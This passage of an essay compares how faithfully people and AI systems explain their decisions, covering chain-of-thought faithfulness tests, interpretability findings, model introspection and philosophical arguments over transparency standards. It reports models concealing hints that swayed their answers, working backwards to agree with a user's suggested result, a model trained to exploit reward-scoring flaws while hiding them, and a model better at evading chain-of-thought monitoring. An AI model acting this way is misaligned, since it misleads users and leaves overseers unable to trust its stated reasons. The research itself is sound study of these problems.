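The laboratory studies show that people can be confidently wrong about their reasons, but they cannot show how often surgeons are wrong about theirs. Someone choosing between two photographs has no training in the task, loses nothing by choosing badly and will never have to defend the choice to a person who can overturn it. A surgeon who recommends an operation may have thought about it for days, written down her reasons and discussed them with colleagues.

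The studies of doctors and magistrates are better evidence, but most of them used written cases. The family doctors judged 130 imaginary patients in a row, which might lead anyone to look mainly at the cholesterol figure. About three quarters of the doctors Evans and colleagues contacted did not take part. Dhami's study of real courts is stronger evidence, but it covered quick decisions that magistrates often made with little information.

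*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* uses evidence of this kind to ask whether people hold machines to an unrealistically high standard.

The evidence supports that paper's doubts about how transparent people are, but an expert's stated reasons still have some value. Other doctors can judge whether a patient's family history justifies the drug, even if his doctor prescribed it for another reason. The patient can also challenge a bad reason, even if it wasn't the doctor's real one.

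A doctor who misdescribes her own policy may still have a good one, but only her patients' results can show whether she does. A health service that wants to know whether its doctors neglect family history or penalise smokers should therefore study their prescriptions rather than ask them. Evans and colleagues recommended clear guidelines and tools for calculating risk, so that doctors would not have to weigh everything in their heads. When they asked the doctors about such protocols, the great majority said they had none or did not follow the ones they had.

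## When a language model states its own reasons

A language model can answer "Why?" as fluently as a doctor can, without a separate explanation method such as LIME. But it writes its reasons the same way it writes everything else, so they may not be faithful to how it reached its answer.

### How a model produces its reasons

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It runs the text so far through its layers, calculates the probability of each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nothing in this procedure ensures that a sentence beginning "I concluded this because" describes the calculation that produced the conclusion.

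A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Researchers found in 2022 that models solved complex problems much better when prompted to write intermediate steps, and companies have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) points out that this work focused on better answers rather than faithful reasoning. The steps can help because the model reads them before it answers, much as a person uses notes on paper. But each token also depends on unwritten calculations in the model's layers. Those calculations could determine the answer before the model writes the steps that lead to it.

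An explanation written after an answer cannot have helped produce that answer. The model receives the question, its own answer and a request for reasons, and continues with the kind of explanation people usually give. It can still use some of the activations that led to the answer, so an accurate report is possible, but a plausible but inaccurate one would fit the question and answer just as well.

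Training can even teach a model to reason backwards. *JPO* (2026) describes a model for predicting criminal judgments that learned from explanations by a second model, which had already seen the court's decision. In early experiments, the second model started from the decision and made up reasons for it. When the researchers made the second model reason from the facts instead, the first model predicted criminal sentences better.

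### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's explanation with its internal calculation. They work at Anthropic and studied its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable replacement for parts of the model out of millions of "features", many of which respond to something people can name. They then graphed how the features influenced one another in producing an answer. To check such graphs, they suppressed features in the original model and saw whether its output changed as predicted.

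For 36 + 59, the graph shows two calculations running side by side. One roughly estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a number near 92. The other uses only the last digits: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model's answer is 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the graph shows a different one. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through training that adjusted its connections until the answers were right. A method learned that way need not match any that people have described.

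The explanation still has some value because carrying the 1 proves that 95 is correct. That makes it a good normative reason for the answer, though not the motivating one. But it would mislead someone who used it to predict the model's mistakes. A child who forgets to carry gets only the sums that need carrying wrong, whereas a model with a poor estimate could be out by ten even in a sum that doesn't.

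The evidence for the last-digit calculation is fairly strong. The same feature was active when the model worked out the publication year of a journal article, and replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the year from 1995 to 1998. Researchers at MIT have a different account, which also doesn't resemble the schoolbook method. According to IAIFI, an American institute for physics and AI research, they found that language models represent numbers as points on helices and add them by rotation.

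### Planting a hint

Most people who want to check a model's reasons cannot trace its features, but they can run an experiment like Maier's with the swinging cord, in which they know what influenced the answer because they put it there. They begin by asking the model a multiple-choice question and recording its answer, say B. Then they ask again with a hint that favours a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it is C. If the model still answers B, or switches to D, they set the case aside. If it switches to C, they read its reasoning to see whether it mentions the professor. The result is a rate:

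$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

If hints change 40 answers out of 100 and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, the rate is 25%. The rate excludes the other 60 cases, so it does not measure how faithful the reasoning is when a hint has no effect.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits the method to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that suggested answers and patterns in answer position swayed models that never mentioned them. In 2025, Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, using six kinds of hint. Young reports that when hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended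 to be longer than faithful ones, so a thorough explanation is not necessarily an honest one. Models trained with rewards that led them to exploit hints more still disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and larger models were not consistently better. The rate also varied by type of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key and 53.9% of those that cited a professor. When the hint was a false statement that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation, the rate was 35.5%.

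These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his criteria were broader and that the model may have changed between the studies. For the same answers, the overall rate was 69.7% when another language model judged the reasoning, but 82.6% when a program first searched it for keywords. This change of method moved one model from seventh place to first. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the switches may have happened by chance. The safer conclusion is that all 12 models sometimes did not mention a hint that had probably changed their answer.

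A user who sees only the final answer may learn even less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young interprets this gap as suppression. But his prompts told the models to select exactly one answer, and a model could leave out the hint simply because it left out its reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) rejects the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A doctor may look at a scan again because a colleague suggested a fracture, diagnose one from the crack she then sees, and truthfully give the crack as her reason. This is a reasonable defence of her report, but if there was no crack, her patient would still want to know about the colleague's suggestion. That case is closer to Young's study, where all the hints pointed to wrong answers.

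Other tests do not need a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and justify it differently each time. *RFEval* (2026) alters the reasoning and checks whether the answer follows. It classified 49.7% of the outputs from 12 reasoning models as unfaithful, mostly because the reasoning and the answer did not take a consistent position. A careful reader might notice some of those cases, but checking accuracy would not reliably reveal them, because accuracy was only weakly related to faithfulness.

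### Medical and legal answers

A doctor who mentions her suspected diagnosis when she consults a model is giving it a hint. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on medical questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. ChatGPT gave the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did. A doctor's passing remark may have less influence than a hint designed for an experiment. But if it sways the model, she will get her own opinion back with seemingly independent reasons for it, and may become more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

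Researchers can also test which parts of a medical explanation affect a model's prediction. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes how Afolabi and colleagues removed reasoning steps one at a time and counted a step as a cause only if the prediction changed without it. This method can miss causes. If a fever and a blood test each point to the same infection, removing either leaves the diagnosis unchanged, though the model may have used both. The review calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how people evaluate clinical reasoning, and it found no clinical study that compared a model's internal representations with its stated reasons.

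Legal reasons are convenient to test because they usually name a statute or precedent. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) replaced the named authority with an unrelated one, kept the facts the same and used the models' activations to see whether the verdict changed. The seven models named the correct authority in at least two thirds of their answers, and some always did. But replacing the authority changed the verdict for at most 21.7% of one set of American legal questions, and for 30% to 76.7% of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court.

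These figures probably make the models look worse than they are. A judge who found an irrelevant statute cited in her papers would ignore it and apply the right one, so a model's unchanged verdict can also be a sign of legal knowledge. The study is better evidence for its narrower claim that a correct citation does not prove that the verdict depended on the cited statute. An auditor who only checked the citations would learn little about how the model decided.

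Changing the facts of a case avoids this problem. For *JPO*, legal experts edited one decisive fact in each of 500 criminal cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury, so that the outcome should change. If the model's prediction stays the same, its reasoning about that fact cannot have determined the prediction, even if the reasoning reads well.

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) re-examined questions about what contracts imply and found that many legally sound conclusions followed strictly from the text only when unstated assumptions were added. Making models reason in a formal language improved their accuracy, but the researchers warn that it did not make the reasoning faithful.

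### What a model's internals add

A hint test can show that a model's written reasoning left something out, but not what the model did instead. Lindsey and colleagues examined what it did in one case. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it has no reliable way to calculate, in a prompt where the user claimed to have got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5, as if it had worked forwards. The graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would give the user's answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning led to the new one. On a problem the model could solve, the square root of 0.64, its answer stayed correct whatever the user suggested.

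The researchers also studied simple medical cases. In one, a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and the model had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and explained that she probably had preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia had been active before the word appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed them, the model asked about loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. The model's stated reason had therefore influenced its choice, although her pregnancy and blood pressure had counted far more than her pain and liver tests.

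A second case was less clear. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain and listed his symptoms as reasons to worry about his heart. But those symptoms only weakly influenced the model's internal features for a possible heart attack, and the researchers could not tell whether the model had weighed different diagnoses against each other. They chose their examples from cases where their method worked, and say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

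### Whether a model can observe itself

The model in the addition example described its calculation wrongly, but other reports that models make about their internal states could still be accurate. Jack Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025) by adding activations for a known concept to a running model, then asking whether it noticed an unusual thought. A report counted as introspection only if it was correct, it depended on the state it described, and the model could not have inferred it from its own earlier text.

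With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named an added concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey found no false alarms in 100 trials without an added concept. In one example, he added a pattern for text in capital letters, and the model reported something to do with shouting before its own writing could have revealed the concept. It also called the thought overly intense, a detail it may have made up.

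Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the card trick with photographs. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, and the model described it as an accident. But when he also added activations for bread earlier in the conversation, the model accepted the word as intended. This suggests that the model's answer drew on its earlier activations and not just on whether the word fitted. It also means that someone who can alter those activations can make a model claim a choice it never made.

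Later work supports part of this. In a 2026 follow-up, Uzay Macar and Li Yang also found modest detection rates and no false alarms in models that anyone can download. The ability was absent before the later stages of training, which turn a model into an assistant. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that such models could often detect something unusual without being able to identify it, and tended to guess common, concrete words. A model that could report only that something had changed its diagnosis would be little help to a patient who wants to know which fact it was.

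In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic offered a possible explanation for why models can report some things and not others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for directions in a model's activations that make the model more likely to use a particular word, immediately or later. The researchers split the model's representation of each concept into a part built from these directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance.

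They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. If it was about to say "soccer", for example, they replaced a small part of its representation of soccer with the matching part for rugby. Swapping this part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in only 5%.

A model can also use information that is not in this reportable part. When the model continued a passage set in the past, it chose words in the right tense, but the concept "past" did not appear in that part. When the researchers asked when the events took place, the concept did appear there as the model read the same passage. So asking a model about its reasons can change what it represents, and its answer may not describe what it was doing before. Gurnee and colleagues caution that their method is approximate and mostly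 finds concepts that a single token can express.

### How far to rely on stated reasons

Incomplete reasons can still help people predict what a model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave models' explanations to other models and asked them to predict how the models being explained would act in related cases. On average, the explanations improved the predictions. About 7% of explanations from the most advanced models were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong, compared with about 15% for two small models. The explanations helped most with a set of diabetes cases and least with moral dilemmas, where people might particularly want to know a model's reasons. Since the predictors were language models, the study does not show that a patient or a judge would benefit as much.

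Developers also read chains of thought to catch a model that is about to do something harmful. For this purpose, a chain of thought only has to include enough of the calculation to reveal the problem. But this kind of monitoring may be getting harder. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* of September 2026 that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than the previous one. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI still concluded that developers need ways to check a model beyond reading its reasoning.

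### Checking a model and checking a doctor

A model is easier to test than a doctor in several ways. Researchers can change one fact and run it again without its first answer affecting the second. This directly tests counterfactual faithfulness, provided the model version is the same. Researchers can also run far more tests. Young ran his models 41,832 times, many more than the number of tests in Evans and colleagues' study of family doctors.

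A developer can record every activation behind a model's answer, and nobody can record a surgeon's brain in comparable detail. But a recording does not by itself explain the answer, as the unclear graph for the man with swollen ankles shows. Patients and their lawyers would also need the developer's cooperation to record a commercial model, while they can at least question the surgeon themselves.

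The surgeon has personal reasons to be careful about what she says. She can lose her licence if she falsifies her notes, and colleagues who have worked with her for years may know whether to believe her. A model has no licence or professional reputation to lose. Its developer can train it to give different reasons, but the training may change only what it says.

Lindsey and colleagues describe a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the programs that score models' answers. The training also penalised it for mentioning those flaws, so it hid its motives when asked about them. But Lindsey and colleagues checked 100 short conversations and found that a feature representing the flaws was active in all of them, whatever the subject.

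## Whether machines should meet the human standard or a higher one

A model may be easier to test than a surgeon, and the reasons it gives may be at least as accurate as hers, but that doesn't settle whether it should have to explain more than she does. Suppose a patient wants a hip replacement. The senior doctor responsible for her care advises against it because her heart is weak and she might not survive the operation. The hospital also has a neural network, trained on the records of past operations, that estimates her risk of dying within a month at 9%. The hospital treats any estimate above 5% as advice not to operate.

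When the patient asks the consultant why, she is satisfied with two sentences about her heart. Requiring the hospital to tell her more than that about the network would be a double standard, because it would demand more transparency from a machine than from a person who makes the same decision. The double standard could still be fair, since some difference between the consultant and the network may make the extra transparency worth having.

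### Reasons instead of brain states

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan made the best-known argument against a double standard in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They think people should have a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, and dispute only what form the explanation should take. They criticized a 2018 report by a UK House of Lords committee, which opposed using any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee was prepared to delay the use of neural networks, and to let regulators require more transparent systems even if they were less accurate.

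The argument against such proposals has five steps:

1. When people make important decisions about others, we accept an explanation in terms of their beliefs and aims.
2. We accept it although it leaves out the brain processes behind the decision and may even misdescribe them.
3. An opaque model can supply an explanation of the same kind.
4. How much transparency a decision calls for depends on what is at stake, and not on whether a person or a machine makes it.
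5. A model that makes the same decision as a person therefore owes no more than this kind of explanation.

The idea of a "kind" of explanation comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three stances people can take towards a thing's behaviour. From the physical stance, they explain it by physics and chemistry; from the design stance, by how its parts work together; and from the intentional stance, by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, her friends want to hear that she overspent last week and is saving for a house. A description of billions of neurons would be accurate but useless to them. Zerilli and colleagues argue that a judge's sentencing decision has the same form as Mary's decision, though it involves more beliefs, and that nobody has ever required a judge to explain it from the design stance. In their view, an explanation too long or technical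 for people to act on is a worse explanation, not an ideal that people fall short of.

For a model, they suggest four styles of explanation that Binns and others had collected, with car insurance as the example. The insurer can tell a driver how much each factor raised or lowered her predicted risk. It can tell her what share of drivers like her got the cheapest rate, or describe a past customer who resembled her. Or it can give her a counterfactual explanation by telling her what would have got her the cheapest rate, such as doing no more than 10% of her driving at night. In the hospital, a counterfactual explanation might be that the patient's predicted risk would have been below 5% if her heart had been stronger.

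Zerilli and colleagues also answer people who think the consultant's position already makes her more trustworthy, because she can lose her job if she errs and nobody can punish a network. They reply that penalties exist because people have bad motives, so penalties only bring people up to the level where machines start. This is true of the network by itself, but the company that sells it has motives too. The consultant may also have to defend her view to her peers. Zerilli and colleagues reply that groups often accept a reason without examining it, and cite a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump a queue for a photocopier if she added "because I have to make copies". That experiment is a poor model of a meeting about a patient's heart, as they partly admit.

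The argument is weakest where it moves from what people accept to what is good enough. The patient may be content with two sentences of explanation because nobody can look inside the consultant's head to give her more, or because she assumes that somebody has checked the consultant's training and results. In the second case, a hospital that gave her two sentences about the network without checking it would be holding the network to a lower standard than the consultant. Zerilli and colleagues would agree, because for medical screening and parole they want both people and machines to be certified beforehand and their performance to be reviewed regularly afterwards.

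### The same opacity with different dangers

Hill (2024), in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, does not dispute the claim that AI and people are equally opaque, but denies that anything follows from it. His version of the argument, which is blunter than the original, is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and if so, nobody should be concerned that it ought to be more transparent. He objects that two decision-makers can be equally opaque and still differ in how dangerous the hidden part is.

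Hill thinks the hidden processes behind human decisions are stable, much the same in everyone, and safe. They evolved slowly and in similar surroundings. Opaque AI changes fast, learns from very different data, and serves whatever goals its makers choose. His extreme example is an AI that might turn the universe into paper clips because it had found a strange way of following its instructions. He thinks no human process, however obscure, would lead a person to do that. An AI that could offer plausible reasons for its decisions would be more worrying, because the reasons would hide the danger. Hill adds that if new kinds of human beings appeared who changed as fast as AI and might care as little about others, nobody should entrust decisions to them either.

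The argument for a higher standard also applies to ordinary medical models. A doctor may be unable to explain everything that worries her about a patient with pneumonia, but she would not be reassured to learn that the patient also had asthma. The pneumonia models learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. Because doctors would not make this error, they would not think to look for it either, so the hospital has a reason to examine a network in ways it need not examine a doctor.

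Hill makes a similar point about discrimination. Zerilli and colleagues had argued that people are biased too, and that a machine's bias, which often comes from unrepresentative data, is easier to correct than prejudice rooted in fear. Hill replies that AI may produce new forms of racism and new ways of hiding them. Another problem with their claim about correction is that they count bias from data as external to the system, on the grounds that it does not change the system's internal structure. Training does change that structure, since it sets the strength of every connection in the network. Somebody has to notice the bias and retrain the network to remove it.

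Hill's claim that human processes are uniform is doubtful, at least for professionals. The Plymouth family doctors disagreed about whether smoking counted for or against treatment, and English magistrates differed in which factor decided their bail cases. People are also not always more stable than machines. A risk score that a hospital has used unchanged for 20 years is more stable than a consultant at the end of a long shift, so by Hill's test it might deserve fewer questions than she does. He could accept this, because he compares whole classes of decision-makers and says the differences between them are a matter of degree.

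It is also unclear whether the kind of transparency a patient receives would reduce the danger. If plausible reasons can disguise a bad process, giving the patient more of them will not help her. The hospital would do better to test the network on unusual patients, or to have experts read its curves if it has any. So Hill gives a good reason to examine the network more strictly before anyone uses it, but a weaker reason to give the patient a longer explanation.

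### When beliefs and aims are the wrong explanation

Some failures make sense only from the design stance. On Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, a faulty sensor gave the wrong angle for the aircraft. An automatic system relied on that one sensor and pushed the nose down, and 189 people died. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and "wanted" to lower it. That explanation is coherent, but it leaves out what engineers most needed to know, that a single broken part could produce the false belief.

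Some philosophers use this case to defend a double standard. Like Zerilli and colleagues, they hold that anyone who makes consequential decisions should be as transparent as is feasible without undue burden. People can often describe an algorithm's design, but neuroscience cannot yet trace a consultant's beliefs to the wiring of her brain, so under this principle the algorithm should be more transparent. These philosophers add that people choose how an algorithm works and can change it, which makes them more responsible for its decisions than for those of another adult.

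Design explanations can apply to people as well as machines. If a man with a neurological disorder shouts obscenities involuntarily, his doctor will cite the disorder, because the man has no aim that would explain them. People and machines differ in how often such an explanation is available. The principle also has a built-in limit. If making the network more transparent greatly reduced its accuracy, the loss might not be reasonable, and the case for the double standard would no longer hold.

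The Boeing case shows that investigators need access to a system's design, but not that passengers or the hip patient do. A hospital could give accident investigators full access to its neural network and still tell patients only which factors counted. The aircraft's system was conventional software written by engineers, so reading the design was enough to reveal its dependence on one sensor. A neural network's mistakes are harder to find from its list of connections.

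The same philosophers have a separate argument about networks like these. Dennett allows people to ascribe a belief to a thing only if doing so helps them predict its behaviour. Imagine a network that recognises dogs in pictures with 1,200 pixels, and suppose that its decision depends heavily on this combination of pixel values:

$$x_1^{7} \cdot \frac{1}{x_2^{3}} \cdot x_4 \cdot \sqrt[3]{x_5}$$

No belief about dogs corresponds to this quantity. Perhaps the network would have found a dog if pixel $x_2$ had been blue, but knowing this will not help anyone predict how it will classify the next picture. If every attempt to find the network's "reasons" fails in this way, the intentional stance does not apply to it, and the third step in the argument against a double standard is false. An approximate explanation in everyday terms does not make that step true, because people cannot check it against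 reasons they have no access to. Until better methods exist, only a design explanation is available.

The conclusion does little for the patient, because a design explanation of such a network would consist of formulas like the one above, which she could not use to question the advice. If the hospital can offer her nothing else, it is natural to infer, as Rudin does, that it should look for a readable model. *All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) concludes instead that showing why a decision is correct better serves the goals of transparency.

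Some human experts would also fail the test. A doctor who recognises a rash at a glance, but cannot say how, is using something like a combination of pixels. Her colleagues can predict what she will say about the next rash only because they recognise rashes in the same way. An approximate explanation of a network is easier to check than the argument implies, because the hospital can enter data for a stronger heart and see whether the result changes.

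### Whether giving a reason binds the person who gives it

When a recruiter tells an applicant that she rejected him for lack of experience, she describes her decision and also takes on an obligation. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, people will call her inconsistent rather than conclude that she only sometimes cares about experience. Philosophers call this effect of explaining oneself mindshaping. On this view, giving a reason commits a person to acting on it, and criticism from others helps to keep her to it. Her explanation may therefore be wrong about her earlier decision and still become a good guide to her later ones.

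Some of the evidence comes from the research that used the card trick with photographs. When researchers showed people the same pairs of faces again, those who had defended a face they had not chosen tended to choose it. In a related experiment, researchers misled participants about which side of a political question they had supported. Many did not notice, and their attitudes shifted toward the side they were told they had supported. The shift was still there a week later, especially among those who had argued for that side.

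A method like LIME does not change the model it explains. Suppose a program predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and a separate method attributes a prediction to age because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices, whereas a parole officer who had wrongly named age might start to rely on it. A patient may trust a machine's reasons because she is used to people who act on the reasons they give, in which case her trust is partly misplaced.

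The argument also applies to decisions that experts cannot explain. A consultant's quick judgement may have begun in medical school as slow reasoning, under rules that her profession had debated, and become automatic with practice. Her intuition then has reasons behind it, even if she has forgotten them. A network, by contrast, forms its connections by fitting data. Defenders of this view admit that people can absorb prejudice in the same way as they absorb good practice.

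Mindshaping may help the consultant's next patient, but it does nothing for the one already refused. The strength of its effect on professionals is also uncertain. If repeated explanation brought decisions into line with stated reasons, experienced magistrates should describe their decisions better than new magistrates do, but in Dhami's study they did not. Most of the Plymouth doctors who cited family history also did not clearly use it in their decisions. Defenders cite how seldom people accuse each other of inconsistency, which is weak evidence in medicine because a patient who sees only her own case cannot detect inconsistency between cases.

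Machines also differ less from people in this respect than they once did. A language model's written reasoning can influence the answer that follows it, though it does not constrain the model in the next conversation. An institution can also make the commitment on a machine's behalf. If the hospital tells patients that the network's advice depends on their hearts, it can test that claim and retrain the network if the claim is false. The patient may be better off with a promise the hospital can check than with the consultant's sincere intention to be consistent.

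### A similar standard for the present

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended that AI systems should meet a similar standard of explanation to people "for the present". The law should require an explanation for a machine's decision whenever it would require one for a person's. A lower standard would let people avoid their duties by handing decisions to machines, while a higher one would cost developers money and might lead them to choose systems that are easier to explain but work less well. Nobody would benefit, for example, from a toaster that could explain why it stopped toasting. For a lender, they thought it might be worth paying more for a slightly less accurate model so that people could verify that it did not discriminate.

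They divide the considerations into two groups. Some concern the decision, such as how much it matters and whether an explanation would help anyone act differently, and these are the same whoever makes it. Others concern the decision-maker, and the working group expected these to determine where the standards should eventually part. It compared the two like this:

| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
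| Strengths | Can explain a decision afterwards | Reproducible, and free of social pressure |
| Weaknesses | May explain inaccurately, and feel social pressure | Need engineering in advance, defined terms and storage |

The need for defined terms matters most when a dispute raises an unexpected question. Suppose the hip patient suspects that her deafness counted against her. She can ask the consultant, who can at least try to answer. But if the hospital never recorded deafness, nobody can find out from its data whether the network used a substitute for it, such as missed telephone appointments. Nobody may know which terms will matter until there is a lawsuit. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that a court could then draw an inference against the side that should have had the information, as courts sometimes do when records are missing.

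The table suits a risk score better than a language model. A language model can explain a decision afterwards without any special engineering, although its explanation may be as inaccurate as a person's. It is also subject to something like social pressure, as the medical tests with planted hints showed. The working group argued that machines, unlike juries, need no protection from having to explain their decisions, because an audience cannot sway them. This is true of a fixed formula but doubtful for a chatbot that has just been told the consultant's opinion.

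A similar standard is also no stricter than the human one. The hospital could satisfy the British rule on consent by telling the patient about the 9% and the alternatives to surgery, without explaining how the network arrived at its figure. The working group offered the recommendation as a first step. It admitted that it had little data on what explanations would cost, and wanted people to revisit the question as technology changed.

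### Scale

Zerilli and colleagues think that more transparency is due when more is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides. A network might assess every candidate for surgery in the country, while a consultant advises a few hundred patients a year. They doubt that this scale distinguishes machines from people, because some people's decisions also affect very many others. A supreme court binds everyone in its jurisdiction, and a head of government can send an army to war.

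This reply implies that a national network should meet a higher standard than a consultant who gives the same patient the same advice. If reach raises the standard for people and machines alike, the network should be compared with a supreme court, or with a committee that writes treatment guidelines for a whole country. People expect such bodies to publish their reasoning and the evidence for it, so expecting the same of the network would not be a double standard.

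Scale does not determine who should receive the extra transparency. The case for letting outside experts examine the network grows with the number of patients it assesses, but each patient's own stakes are the same whether it has assessed one person or a million.

### The same error many times

A separate worry is that copies of a model all make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same rare combination of illnesses, and each sees a different doctor. If every doctor independently has a 5% chance of giving the wrong advice, about 50 patients will get wrong advice, and the number will almost certainly be between 30 and 70. If one model advises all the patients instead, and there is a 5% chance that it has learned a wrong rule for this combination, the average is still 50, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

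The variance, a measure of how widely the number of errors can spread around its average, is

$$n\,p\,(1-p)\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients, $p$ is the chance of an error for each patient, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors in any two cases. With 1,000 patients and a 5% chance of error, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 7 errors if $\rho$ is 0 and about 218 if $\rho$ is 1.

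Real doctors fall somewhere in between, because they attend similar schools and follow the same guidelines. A correlation of only 0.1 would raise the standard deviation to about 69. So doctors share errors too, though identical copies of a network are the extreme case. Shared errors also weaken the protection patients get from a second opinion, which they value. A patient who doubts her consultant can ask another, but a second hospital with the same network will give her the same result.

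Uniformity has advantages too. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that an algorithm scores identical cases the same way, whereas two judges, or one judge on two occasions, may not. Repeated errors form a pattern that people can find. Stewart (2026), in the legal study *Beyond Explanation: Evidentiary Rights for Algorithmic Accountability*, describes how the American agency that enforces employment discrimination law used the results for many applicants to show that iTutorGroup's hiring software had filtered out older people. The company settled for $365,000. Once people find such an error, engineers can correct it in every copy of the software, which is quicker than persuading 1,000 doctors to change their habits.

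Whether this calls for more explanation depends on how people could have found the error. They could detect the hiring software's error by looking at the applicants it rejected, but the pneumonia model's error left no similar evidence, so people had to see the rule itself. The more patients a wrong rule could affect, the stronger the reason to look for it before the model is used.

### Cheap inspection

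Stewart gives two further reasons to scrutinise algorithms more than people. First, a lawyer can cross-examine a consultant but not a scoring program. Second, a program is easier to test than a consultant. It produces exact scores, such as 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80, so people can change one detail and see whether the score crosses the threshold. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* likewise describes algorithms as easier than judges to fix and to check for bias, and as more transparent if they are interpretable.

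This difference weakens Zerilli and colleagues' argument, even by their own reasoning. They accept that a stricter standard would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and fairer than people, since otherwise there would be little point in using them. They saw no similar case for transparency because, as far as they knew, nobody had claimed that machines could be more transparent than people. Researchers have since traced and altered parts of a language model's calculations, which they cannot do with a consultant's thinking. The results are still patchy, but it now looks plausible that machines could be more transparent.

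If inspecting the network is easy and might prevent a death, the hospital should inspect it, even though it cannot inspect the consultant in the same way. Fairness to a machine seems a poor reason to skip an easy test. But the test is easy only for someone who has the model, and the families suing UnitedHealth do not have it.

The network is easy to test, which also reduces the need for some explanations. A hospital that can try it on 10,000 altered records may learn more about its behaviour from the results than from any account of its reasons. The hospital has to rely more on the consultant's own account of her decisions.

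### Mental privacy

People, unlike machines, have a right to keep some of their thoughts private. Even if a scanner could reveal every association behind the consultant's advice, most people would probably object to a law that required her to be scanned. So how much explanation people accept from her may be a compromise between the patient's interest in knowing and the consultant's interest in privacy. The network has no interest in privacy, so the compromise is no guide to how much the hospital should reveal about it.

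The argument from privacy may be the clearest one for a double standard, because it would hold even if people and machines were equally opaque, safe and accurate. Its scope is narrow, though, because doctors already give up much of their privacy at work, where colleagues read their notes and auditors count their patients' deaths. A surgeon may keep her passing thoughts about a patient private, but privacy doesn't exempt her from having her results compared with those of other surgeons.

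Other people's privacy can limit what a hospital reveals about a network, because an explanation that describes a past patient with the same result might identify him. Companies also keep secrets. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that discussion of black boxes focuses on technical complexity and neglects the deliberate withholding of information. A comparison with the brain does not excuse a company that keeps its formula secret, because the company could disclose it, whereas a consultant cannot disclose how her neurons produced her advice. The company's commercial interest may deserve some protection, but it is not a form of mental privacy.

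### What each position asks in the hip patient's case

Everybody in this debate would ask roughly the same of the consultant. They differ over the network:

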